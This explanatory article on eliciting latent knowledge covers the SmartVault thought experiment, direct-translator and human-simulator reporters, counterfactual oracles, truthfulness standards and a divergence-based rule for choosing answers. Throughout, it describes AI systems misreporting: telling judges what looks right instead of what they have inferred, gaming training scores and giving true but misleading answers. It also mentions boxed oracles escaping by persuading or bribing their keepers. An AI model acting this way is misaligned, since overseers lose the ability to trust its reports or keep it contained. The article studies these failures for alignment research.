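# Eliciting accurate answers from AI systems when human judges cannot check them directly

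## Asking a question whose answer nobody can check

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world when the people questioning it cannot check the answer. Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. A person asks a question and rates the replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. This pushes the system towards right answers when the rater can tell them from wrong ones, but otherwise towards answers that look right to the rater and may be wrong. The problem belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. Its name and standard example come from a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group.

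*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other devices that can act on the room). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. Its central component is a predictor, a learned model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge whether the outcome in predicted footage is good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

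The weakness is that the search chooses action sequences by the footage they produce. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others let a robber take it and leave a convincing fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and if the footage is the same, so is the score. Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras is sensible but do not want to depend on it. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the cameras at once, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from his own security system is in an unstable position.

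The predictor is better placed than the owner to know whether the diamond is safe. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the robber has taken the real one. It could hardly make that prediction without representing the tampering in some form, since otherwise it would have predicted an empty pedestal. The proposal is therefore to ask the predictor, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If it answers no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

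### What the predictor has and the judge lacks

The judge is the owner or anyone else who asks the questions or rates the answers. The judge and the predictor each have a world model. Paul Christiano, one of the report's three authors, had defined this term earlier in 2021 in the post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. A world model in his sense consists of a set of possible courses of events, a probability for each, a set of possible observations, and a rule that gives the observation each course of events would produce. In the vault, "the robber swaps the diamond and leaves" is a course of events and the video is the observation. The diamond's location is a latent fact, meaning the judge cannot observe it directly, whether or not the predictor can infer it.

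Two courses of events can produce the same video, in which case the judge cannot tell from the video alone which one happened. The judge can still compute a posterior probability, which is the probability of a course of events given the video. To do this, the judge rules out every course of events that would have produced a different video and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. The result depends heavily on the probabilities the judge started with.

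Christiano and colleagues supply figures that show how heavily. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The action sequence has an innocent-looking feature, call it X, such as repeated access to one location in memory, and X is in fact the first step towards corrupting the camera. Given X, the predictor puts the probability of tampering at 49 percent. The judge can see X but does not know what it does, and puts the probability at 1 percent. Both give the vault about a 1 percent chance of really stopping the robber. Before anyone looks at the video, then, the predictor expects with probability of about 50 percent that the diamond will look safe, and the judge expects it with probability of about 2 percent. Now the video arrives and the diamond looks safe. Dividing the one figure by the other gives

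- for the predictor, P(tampering | X, looks safe) ≈ 0.49 / 0.50 = 0.98;
- for the judge, P(tampering | X, looks safe) ≈ 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.50.

The judge reasoned correctly. The judge and the predictor saw the same video and applied the same rule, so the whole gap between them comes from what the predictor has learned about X. A judge who had never thought of tampering would do even worse and end up certain that the diamond was safe.

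Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of what it means for a predictor to "know" something, so they use informal criteria. The question should concern something concrete in the world, and the rival answers should be very different. The system should be able to predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its computation should track the fact in question, and that tracking should help the system predict well. A quick swap of a diamond for a fake meets all of these criteria. They set aside murkier cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years. The criteria are much easier to apply to an imagined predictor, whose workings we can stipulate, than to a real neural network, where someone would first have to find the feature.

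### Two reporters with the same marks

Questioning the predictor requires a reporter, an additional part of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is on human labels, answers that people have written down as correct. Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so Christiano and colleagues start with easy ones. They imagine a weak AI operating the vault, so weak that people can follow everything it does. It may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that people notice. Training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels, and the hope is that it will still answer correctly when people can no longer follow what the AI does.

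Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has computed into the judge's concepts, which requires some map from one world model to the other. It outputs the intended answer, which the report describes as what the human *should* believe. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and outputs a prediction of what a person who saw them *would* believe.

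Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they would reply as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | A diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The robber walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber props a crooked photograph in front of the lens and takes the diamond | Plainly a photograph | No | No |
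| The robber corrupts the camera without trace and takes the diamond | A diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

The training cases can include only the first three rows, because those are the only ones a person can label with confidence. The two reporters give different answers on the fourth row, which is the case the owner wanted a reporter for.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of the contest for solutions that ARC ran after the report, gives an example in which the answers of the direct translator and the human simulator diverge abruptly. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The theft is almost the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, so the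 direct translator's answer barely changes. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is missing on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a "human simulator" may aim only to answer correctly, although the name suggests a system that wants to please. It goes wrong because it reasons for itself, roughly as a person would, when it could have read the answer off the predictor. A better motive would not fix this, because the reporter would still not consult the predictor, where the information is.

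None of this shows that training does produce human simulators. The SmartVault is a thought experiment, which its authors call a simplified caricature. They find it plausible at first sight that training would find the direct translator, but they claim that the labels cannot determine which of the two it finds. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of this claim for training on feedback.

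### From oracles to reporters

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older than the SmartVault. In the 2010s researchers called such a system an oracle, and they worried mainly that it might escape. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers a boxed AI that can affect the world only through its answers, and supposes, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would lead to its release, perhaps by persuading or bribing its keepers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions limiting an oracle to yes-or-no answers, which would give it less room to bring this about. The literature goes back at least to a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites that paper for the argument that isolation offers little protection if the oracle is at odds with its users. It also names the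 "Scientist AI" of Bengio and colleagues, which joins a world model to a question-answering machine, as a prominent current proposal of the same type.

Restricting an oracle's output does not help the vault's owner learn whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. That is already a yes-or-no question, and a human simulator answers it wrongly even when it is securely boxed.

Christiano addressed this other difficulty in his 2021 posts. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about what is going on. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner would like to hear about the merger. Christiano distinguishes an "intended policy", which reports what the AI has inferred, from an "instrumental policy", which gives whatever answers score well in training, for instance by predicting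 what a person would say. These were forerunners of the direct translator and the human simulator, though the instrumental policy is broader than the human simulator because it covers any way of gaming the score. The December report shifted the focus from the system's strategy to the structure of the reporter. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of it, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report credits researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long been interested in that difficulty, with seeing its importance. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which tries to prepare models for stricter oversight than they meet in training, still describes its problem in terms of the direct translator and the human simulator.

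### True, honest, approved, useful

"The right answer" can mean at least four things here. An answer is true if it fits the facts. It is honest if it matches what the model believes, which is also how Friedl and colleagues use the word. It is approved if the judge rates it as correct on the evidence the judge has. It is useful if the judge does better with it than without it. In everyday cases the four mostly coincide, so people switch between them without noticing.

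An answer can be true, honest, approved by the judge or useful without being any of the other three. Suppose a robber has taken the diamond out through a tunnel and the camera shows a fake. The model has wrongly inferred that he left over the roof. The judge, who has watched the video and sees what looks like the diamond, asks what has happened to it. "It went out through the tunnel" is true but dishonest, because it contradicts what the model inferred, and the judge will mark it wrong. "It went out over the roof" is honest but false, and the judge will mark that wrong too. "It is still on the pedestal" is false and dishonest, but the judge will approve it. "It is on the pedestal, but the weight sensor underneath has failed" is false and dishonest in both halves, and the judge, who has noticed no fault, will rate it below the third answer. But only this answer leads an engineer to check the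 room, where he finds the fake while the robber can still be caught.

This sort of lie is useful only when the judge distrusts the reporter. If the judge had been willing to believe the reporter, the honest answer would have been far more useful, because it was wrong about the roof but right about the theft. An answer's usefulness therefore depends partly on the judge, and a method that rewards only usefulness may reward manipulation.

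A model can also give an unhelpful answer without lying. In his post on world model mismatches, Christiano imagines a plan that involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of and that could easily overpower them. The judge asks whether people are in control of the situation. The model translates its picture of the world into the judge's concepts, but none of those concepts corresponds to the machines, so the translation omits them and the model answers yes. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable. He reasoned that events people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences people do understand, and a judge can ask about those consequences. He was not confident of this, and the argument assumes that the model has reasoned about those consequences or could do so.

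An honest answer can still be false because the model can be wrong, as the example of the robber on the roof shows. Christiano and colleagues describe another case, in which a trusted person operates the vault and labels the results. The operator may find a trick that fools the AI as well as the people watching, and the direct translator then gives a wrong answer even though it accurately reports what the AI has inferred. Some facts are unavailable to both the model and the judge. If the video shows an encrypted message and nobody has the key, neither the predictor nor the judge can recover the text, and the predictor's best answer is "I don't know." Elicitation can recover only what the model has worked out. This complicates any experiment that scores elicited answers against the truth, because a wrong answer may come from a reporter that misreports or from a predictor that lacked the information,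 and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

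## What counts as an accurate answer when model and judge describe the world differently

Getting a true statement out of an AI system is fairly easy if the statement concerns something that people can define exactly. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made this point in 2017 in *True understanding comes from passing exams*. The system only has to report a formal property of its own model, such as the value it predicts for a measurement. But a person who hears the report may not understand it, or may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

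### Getting a true number

Armstrong's "True answers from AI" describes a way to get such a number. The system sits in a box and can send out one message, a number q between 0 and 1. Its operators want to know the expected value of some quantity u, which also lies between 0 and 1. If u is 1 when a certain event happens and 0 when it does not, the expected value is the event's probability. In rare cases, a random process erases the message before anyone can read it. The system's score is 2qu − q² if the message is erased and zero otherwise.

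Let Q be the value the system expects u to have, and suppose that erasure is independent of u. The expected score after an erasure is 2qQ − q². The slope of this curve is 2Q − 2q, which is zero only at q = Q, and the curve bends downwards everywhere, so the system does best by reporting exactly what it expects. If it gives an event a probability of 0.7, its expected score is 0.49 for reporting 0.7, 0.45 for 0.5 and 0.40 for 1. Penalising the squared error leads to the same report, because −(q − u)² equals 2qu − q² − u², and the choice of q does not affect u².

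The two rules create different incentives if the system can influence u other than through its message. Under the first rule, the system's best expected score is Q², so it has a reason to push u up. Under squared error, its best expected score is minus the variance of u, so it has a reason to make u predictable. The construction therefore depends on the box as well as the formula.

Erasure also removes an incentive to manipulate readers. A message that people read can change the thing it predicts, and a system with a stake in the outcome could exploit that. Armstrong's system is scored only when nobody reads its message, so it gains nothing by frightening or flattering readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, called this design a counterfactual oracle and trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company's profit was a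 fixed number if nobody saw the prediction. If investors saw it, the profit was 70 percent of that number plus 60 percent of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions, so its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones that people read.

The scoring also requires an outcome that a machine can record. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useless unless someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The vault's owner could use this method to get a true answer about what the camera will show at noon, but not about whether the diamond will be there, unless he could check for it in a way that a robber could not corrupt.

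Even where the scoring works, the answer may be misleading or incomprehensible. Armstrong imagines a system that truthfully reports that a strategy will reduce the incidence of cancer but omits that this is because everyone will be dead. His mock example of an incomprehensible answer relates the ratios of several obscure proteins to the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit, which would baffle a layman and barely help an expert. The two faults can also occur together. If people have a good formal definition of having cancer and no such definition of being alive, they can establish that the plan gets rid of cancer but not whether anyone survives it. Armstrong proposed scoring the system on how well its listener could answer questions afterwards, which is one way of choosing answers by their effect on belief.

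### Two world models and a map between them

In his post on world model mismatches, Christiano formalizes what a translation into the judge's concepts would have to do. He writes the human world model as (S, P, Ω, O), where S is the set of possible courses of events, P gives their probabilities, Ω is the set of possible observations, and O maps each course of events to its observation.

A further function, Answer, takes a question and a probability distribution over S and returns a reply in ordinary language. The reply can be quite subtle. To the question whether there is a cat in the room, it might be that there was one until recently but it has probably just left. A person who sees the observation ω and reasons without error then gives

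HumanAnswer(question, ω) = Answer(question, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

This is the predicted answer of an idealised person. Christiano does not think human cognition really works like this. He simplifies it to isolate one difficulty, which he expects to remain in more realistic settings.

The AI has a world model of the same form, (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It shares Ω with the human because both see the same video, but its courses of events may look quite different. It might represent objects as collections of small parts that can drift from one object to another, or classify plants without any category for trees. The correspondence c takes each state in S′ to a state in S, for example by grouping the parts into objects. The intended answer is

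IntendedAnswer(question, ω) = Answer(question, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Applying c to a distribution gives each human state the total probability of the AI states that correspond to it.

Suppose someone watches a room through a camera and asks whether there is a cat in it. The watcher and the AI have both learned that the feed shows a cat 31 percent of the time (the figures are invented). The watcher believes that when the feed shows a cat, there almost always is one, and assigns probabilities of 30 percent to REAL (a cat and a working camera), 1 percent to FAKE (no cat and a doctored feed) and 69 percent to EMPTY (no cat and a working camera). The AI has worked out that somebody regularly tampers with the feed, and it distinguishes more possibilities than the watcher does.

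| State in the AI's model | Probability | The video shows | c takes it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal on the sofa | 1% | A cat | REAL |
| An animal on the rug | 1% | A cat | REAL |
| The camera's software replays old footage | 20% | A cat | FAKE |
| A device on the cable feeds in old footage | 9% | A cat | FAKE |
| Nothing in the room, camera working | 69% | An empty room | EMPTY |

Now suppose the video shows a cat. To get the intended answer, the AI rules out the last row and divides the other four probabilities by 0.31. Mapping the results through c gives about 6 percent for REAL and 94 percent for FAKE, so the intended answer is that there is almost certainly no cat. HumanAnswer uses the same video with the watcher's P and O. Dividing 0.30 by 0.31 gives about 97 percent for REAL, so its answer is that there is almost certainly a cat.

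HumanAnswer also amounts to a map from the AI's states to the human's, which Christiano writes as c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)). It takes a state in the AI's model, works out the video that state would produce, and returns what a person would infer from the video. The states in the first four rows all produce a video of a cat, so c* returns the same inference for all four and loses the difference between a cat and a recording. A later section covers which of the two answers training tends to find.

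Predictive accuracy on the feed can't distinguish these models, since both predict a cat 31 percent of the time. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising the point that models with identical predictions can have entirely different internal structures. Christiano assumes that a sensible c exists, and Wentworth and Lorell prove when one is guaranteed. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world and each use a hidden variable to explain how the parts are connected. The first agent can be certain that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent uses, only if two conditions hold. The parts must be independent of each other once the first agent's variable is known, and either part alone must be enough to determine that variable. Temperature meets both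 conditions, at least approximately, for a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and chunks that are far apart reveal almost nothing about each other beyond their common temperature.

The second condition is necessary because the other agent might use one of the observable parts as its variable. So a concept is guaranteed to translate into any such model only if it can be recovered from either part alone. "There is a cat in the room" fails this test if one of the parts is a video that someone can fake. The theorem allows small errors, but it measures them on average, so rare tampering barely counts. A judge's concept could therefore translate almost perfectly overall and still have no guarantee in the cases where the video is faked. A good translation may still exist. Wentworth and Lorell note that children learn words from a few examples and that different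 neural networks seem to converge on similar representations, which suggests that different minds often use similar concepts.

Other formal work on elicitation assumes the correspondence in some form. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a linear translation, in which each feature of the human's description is a weighted sum of features in the model's. Friedl and colleagues define the honest answer as the most probable value under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. They assume that the agent and its developers recognise the same variables, and they admit that without this assumption it may be hard even to say what an honest answer is. Christiano's definition has the same difficulty, because the intended answer is only as well defined as c.

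### What the translation loses

In the cat example, c merges the doctored software with the device on the cable, so the watcher learns that the feed is false but not where to look for the fault. More is lost in Christiano's example of an AI whose model tracks bacteria and a human whose model does not. The human thinks of "sick" as a basic and rather unpredictable condition, so c can report that Alice is sick while dropping everything about which bacteria live where. A person without even that concept would see Alice's coughing as noise, though real people can usually recognize that something is wrong with her. Sometimes the answer c gives can only be approximate. If Alice carries a few unusual bacteria that will never make her ill, neither "sick" nor "not sick" is quite right, and it would be better for the AI to describe the complication. Christiano does not think safety requires that description,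 but the case makes him wonder whether the intended answer is the right target.

Christiano's tiny machines, which could overpower people who have no concept of them, are the case where the loss might be fatal. His general reason for optimism was that such events matter only through consequences people do understand. Here, he argues that people mainly need to stay safe and deliberate well. If they do both, they will eventually learn about the machines and can then judge whether they were really in control. The machines would therefore have to corrupt the deliberation itself. Suppose they nudge events in the brain that people regard as random, so that people end up deciding to make more paperclips. Each nudge still looks like noise after translation, but the AI can report that the noise leans towards paperclips, and people can object to that without knowing how the machines work. Christiano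 also considers an AI that does not trace the consequences in detail over decades. He argues that if it chose the machines for their long-term effect, it must have reasoned about that effect in some abstract way, and people need to hear that reasoning.

The paperclip example works because someone asks about paperclips. A long run of apparently random events will lean in some direction under many descriptions, and IntendedAnswer answers only the question asked. A broader question, such as whether anything is distorting our decisions, would cover more cases, but the answer would depend on what counts as distortion, which c cannot determine. The argument about long-term effects also applies only to harm that the AI causes, or could prevent, by reasoning about it. If the AI builds machines to clean the soil and they slowly poison it, the argument does not cover that harm unless someone has worked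 out that it will happen. Christiano could fairly reply that this is ordinary ignorance, not a mismatch of concepts. But his argument requires people to survive until they understand what happened, so it offers the least protection against quick, irreversible damage.

People can also learn new concepts, which adds states to S and gives c more to map to. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. One of their examples is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues say people have yet to grasp the general idea behind it. They also cite research in which four leading chess grandmasters learned new concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. They prefer a new word to a long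 description because the description would be cumbersome and people could not easily combine it with other words. The chess result is encouraging, but each of the four grandmasters had won a world championship title, and chess has fixed rules and clear winners. A vault owner who has to learn about an unfamiliar kind of theft has neither comparable expertise nor such a well-defined subject.

### Questions that the facts do not settle

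The function Answer returns a reply for any question and any distribution over S, but ordinary language often does not determine one, even for a judge who knows all the relevant facts.

Vagueness is the mildest case. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) suggest scoring vague statements, such as a prediction that something will happen "around 2pm", between 0 and 1 for accuracy instead of calling them true or false. For ambiguous statements, they would score each reading and weight it by how likely a listener is to adopt it. For example, "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height, but not if it refers to volume. If nine listeners in ten would think of height, the statement scores 0.9.

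A question can also rest on a false assumption. Suppose no robber has been near the vault and the owner asks, "Has the robber brought the diamond back?" Answering "no" is technically correct, but it leaves the owner believing that a robber took the diamond. To answer well, the reporter needs to be able to reject the question, which it can't do if it is restricted to yes and no, as some oracle designs propose for safety.

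In new situations, a concept may stop applying. A gas heated at one end has a different temperature in each region, so no single number is "the temperature of the gas". "Control" may also stop applying. People learned to apply the word to other people and to machines they could switch off, and two judges who understood the tiny machines perfectly might still disagree about whether anyone was in control of them. The intended answer then depends partly on a decision about how to extend the word to the new case. If the reporter answered yes or no, it would be making that decision for the judge. It would do better to describe the facts and say that the word does not fit them.

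Competent judges disagree about ordinary claims too. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for news reporting by AI, agreement among experts who checked the factuality of claims was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most of the disagreement came from differences in how strictly the experts applied the standard, and relatively little from different views of the facts. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most states". In Christiano's terms, such experts have much the same distribution over S but different versions of Answer.

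*DeepFact* (2026) found similar problems in published datasets, whose labels researchers commonly treat as true. An automatic fact-checker disagreed with 29 labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with abstracts. In 12 cases, the abstract did not support the label. Experts judged the other 17 blind. They were not confident enough to settle 7, and they sided with the checker on 4 of the remaining 10. On another dataset, ExpertQA, experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims and sided with the checker on 28. These experts could use search engines and language models, so some of that agreement may come from relying on the same sources as the checker. Even so, a "correct" label looks more like a judgment that other competent people might revise than a fact about the world.

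A system could avoid some of these disputes by reporting a probability and letting the judge decide how high is high enough. This would work well for the diamond but would not help with "most states", because two experts could agree on exactly which governments had said what and still disagree about whether the claim was fair.

### Standards for truth and standards for knowledge

Evans and colleagues propose a rule for AI systems that works despite such disagreements. It forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood depends on the setting and should fall as AI improves. A statement that is more than 50 percent likely to be true may still break the rule if the system makes it far too confidently. Where the evidence is disputed, as with the effect of minimum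 wages on employment, the system may say almost anything if it makes its uncertainty clear.

Evans and colleagues base their rule on truth rather than honesty, partly because nobody is sure what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also fear that if training demands honesty but rewards a convenient falsehood, the system could come to believe the falsehood. But a rule about truth needs an evaluator who can find out what is true. Evans and colleagues say that evaluators should understand any important topic at least as well as the system does. Otherwise they must either penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept them and allow it to lie. In 2021 they wrote that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but they expected this to change. The owner of the vault already understands less than the system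 does. Evans and colleagues suggest testing for negligence by comparing systems with one another, but this may not help him either. They concede that the test fails when all the systems have an incentive to make the same false statement, and a group of human simulators would all report that the diamond was safe.

The rule also permits Armstrong's sentence about cancer, because the sentence is true. Evans and colleagues treat avoiding misleading truths as part of a broader ideal, and rely on follow-up questions to expose them. A user might ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind. If the system's statement was misleading, a truthful system would have to say yes. This protects users only if they think to ask, as with Christiano's reply about the tiny machines.

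Philosophers called contextualists go further and hold that the setting affects what it takes to count as knowing something. A computer scientist may say over lunch that we know P ≠ NP, a conjecture that implies some problems are much harder to solve than to check, and deny it an hour later in a seminar because nobody has proved it. Contextualists think both remarks can be correct. In *Truthful AI*, the setting changes only how much risk of falsehood is tolerable, not whether a statement is false. If a judge asks whether the system *knows* that the diamond is safe, the answer under contextualism depends on a standard that the judge may never have stated. The system could meet a lax standard when the judge had a strict one in mind.

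Contextualism is a plausible account of how people talk, but it does not tell a judge which standard to adopt when a mistake would be serious. One demanding standard comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Answers can be put to a similar test. HumanAnswer fails it in the cat example because it is "yes" whenever the video shows a cat, even when the feed is a recording. By the AI's figures, it is therefore wrong 94 percent of the time a cat appears on the screen.

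## Choosing the answer that leaves the judge's beliefs closest to the model's

One way to choose an answer is to predict what the judge would believe after hearing each candidate, and to give the one that brings the judge's beliefs closest to the model's. As a formula, the rule is

a* = argmin over a of D(P_model(w) || P_judge(w | q, a)).

w is a possible state of the world. P_model(w) is the probability the model gives w, and P_judge(w | q, a) is the probability the judge would give w after asking question q and hearing answer a. "Argmin over a" means the answer that makes the rest of the expression smallest. D is a divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if the two agree exactly.

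The rule requires a prediction of the judge's beliefs. A human simulator would give that prediction as its answer, whereas a model following the rule uses it to work out how each answer would change those beliefs.

### The judge's extra surprise

The usual choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, derive it from the surprise a listener can expect. In their setting, a speaker has seen something that the listener has not, and sends a message about it. Later, both learn the true state. In information theory, the surprise of learning that w is true is −ln p nats, where p is the probability the person had given to w. The surprise is 0 for someone who was certain of w, 0.69 for someone who gave it 50 percent, and 4.61 for someone who gave it 1 percent.

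With the model as speaker and the judge as listener, the judge's extra surprise at learning w is ln P_model(w) − ln P_judge(w | q, a). The model does not know which state will turn out to be true, so it averages over all of them and weights each by its own probability:

D(P_model || P_judge) = Σ P_model(w) × ln[ P_model(w) / P_judge(w | q, a) ].

The average difference in surprise between speaker and listener depends on whose probabilities weight it. Égré and colleagues consider two states, to which the speaker gives probabilities of 90 and 10 percent and the listener gives 50 percent each. If the first state is true, the listener is more surprised than the speaker by 0.59 nats. If the second is true, the speaker is more surprised by 1.61 nats. The listener is more surprised by 0.37 nats on average under the speaker's probabilities, but the speaker is more surprised by 0.51 nats under the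 listener's. Égré and colleagues use the speaker's probabilities because the speaker has made a truthful observation and is better informed. Doing the same for an AI system assumes that the model knows better than the judge. If the model is confidently wrong, the rule selects the answer that brings the judge's beliefs closest to the model's mistaken ones.

Reversing the direction, to D(P_judge || P_model), weights the average by the judge's probabilities and so penalises different errors. Suppose the model gives theft 90 percent, and one answer would leave the judge 99.9 percent sure of theft while another would leave him at 60 percent. In the rule's direction the divergences are 0.37 and 0.23, so the hesitant judge is the better result. In the reverse direction they are 0.10 and 0.31, so the overconfident judge is. If the first answer made him completely certain, its divergence in the rule's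 direction would be infinite, because he would have ruled out something the model thinks possible. In the reverse direction it would be only 0.11. The rule's direction seems right for guarding a diamond, since a judge who has wrongly ruled out theft will stop looking for a thief. Égré and colleagues point out that the infinite penalty has the same effect as the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that one should not say what one believes to be false.

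The same formula can also measure how much an answer changes a listener's beliefs. *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse*, by Warstadt and Agha, tests whether the size of this change predicts how relevant people find the answer. On this measure, a racegoer who was 99 percent sure of a horse and hears that the race is now level changes their beliefs more (1.61 nats) than one who starts at 50 percent and hears that the horse has taken a huge lead (0.64). In tests on 150 short dialogues, the measure predicted people's ratings less well than the plain difference between the probabilities before and after the answer. Measuring the change would be useless for choosing honest answers, because a lie that overturns a true belief changes the listener's beliefs as much as a correction does. The rule avoids this problem by measuring distance from a fixed target, the model's beliefs.

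### Three answers about the diamond

Suppose the vault's owner asks whether the diamond is still there before he has looked at the screen. The possible states are that it is safe, that a robber has stolen it and faked the camera feed, and that a robber has stolen it in plain view. The model, working from other sensors, gives these 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 (the figures are invented). The divergence for "it is there" is

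0.10 ln(0.10/0.98) + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.01) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ −0.23 + 3.78 + 0.08 = 3.63,

and nearly all of it comes from the faked camera, which the judge would then think very unlikely.

| Answer | Judge's beliefs afterwards (safe, faked, plain view) | Divergence over the three states | Divergence if only "safe or gone" counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is there" | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.63 | 3.20 |
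| "It is gone" | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.76 | 0 |
| "It is probably gone, and the video is fake" | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

The longest answer scores best by far when beliefs are compared over all three states. But if the only question is whether the diamond is safe or gone, "it is gone" scores a perfect 0, because it leaves the judge at 10 percent for safe and 90 percent for gone, the same as the model. The judge would still wrongly think that the robber probably walked out in front of a working camera, and he might trust that camera again.

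The choice of variables therefore decides the result. Merging states can never increase a KL divergence, so errors about any distinction the designer leaves out are not penalized. Including every distinction does not help, because the model would then have to inform the judge about irrelevant details such as the robber's shoe size. The formula also gives no extra weight to the distinctions the judge's decisions depend on. Someone has to decide in advance what the judge needs to know, and the judge may be unable to do so for an unfamiliar kind of theft.

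### Why a vague answer can beat a precise one

*Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) describes a speaker who has a rough idea of how many people attended an event. The number is a multiple of ten from 0 to 80, and the listener starts with no idea which. The speaker's probabilities, as rounded in the paper, are 64 percent for 40, 16 percent each for 30 and 50, and 1 percent each for 10, 20, 60 and 70. Her best precise message is "between 10 and 70", which leaves the listener with seven equally likely values and a divergence of 0.89 nats between the speaker's beliefs and the listener's. "Between 30 and 50" would very probably be true, but its divergence is infinite because it rules out four values that the speaker thinks possible.

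"Around 40" does better, with a divergence of 0.65. The listener takes it to mean "within some distance of 40", where the distance could be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. The value 40 is within all five distances, 30 and 50 are within four of them, and so on down to 0 and 80, which are within only one. If the listener thinks the five distances equally likely, the probabilities fall from 20 percent for 40 to 4 percent each for 0 and 80. The message gives a total of 8 percent to 0 and 80, which the speaker has excluded, but unlike "between 10 and 70", it conveys that the middle is more likely than the ends.

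The economist Barton Lipman had proved a seemingly opposite result, that vague language can never do strictly better than precise language when speaker and listener each respond as well as possible to the other. Égré and Spector explain that the two results use different definitions of vagueness. Lipman calls a language vague if the speaker sometimes describes the same observation in different words, while Égré and Spector call a word vague if its meaning leaves something open, as "around" leaves open how close the number is. A speaker who says "around 40" every time she has the same evidence is precise by Lipman's definition but vague by theirs.

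Their comparison leaves out explicit statements of probability, which they consider cumbersome. An AI system could easily list all nine percentages, and a listener who accepted them would end up with the speaker's beliefs and a divergence of 0. So the result shows that a vague phrase can be the best choice among short, ordinary phrases. It matters for AI mainly because human judges have limited patience and may understand "around 40" more accurately than a list of nine percentages.

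Égré and colleagues develop the idea in a rational speech act model, in which speaker and listener reason about each other. The model starts with a literal listener, who knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words for that listener, preferring messages with low divergence. A second listener knows how the speaker chooses, and infers that if she said "around 40" when she could have said "between 10 and 70", she probably thinks the middle values likely. A second speaker then chooses words for this better-informed listener, and so on. With each round, the listener takes "around 40" as a stronger hint that the middle values are likely. Similarly, a judge who learns how an AI system selects its answers will start to interpret the same sentences differently, so a previously accurate prediction of his beliefs may become wrong.

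### Where the rule comes from, and its nearest uses in AI

The formula comes from these models of human communication. Armstrong suggested a similar aim for AI, that an oracle's goal might be to make people's beliefs more accurate while leaving their values almost unchanged, but he gave no formula. Nobody appears to have proposed using the formula to choose an AI system's answers to questions that the judge cannot check. That application is a reconstruction that combines Armstrong's aim with the linguists' measure, though some AI research comes close to it.

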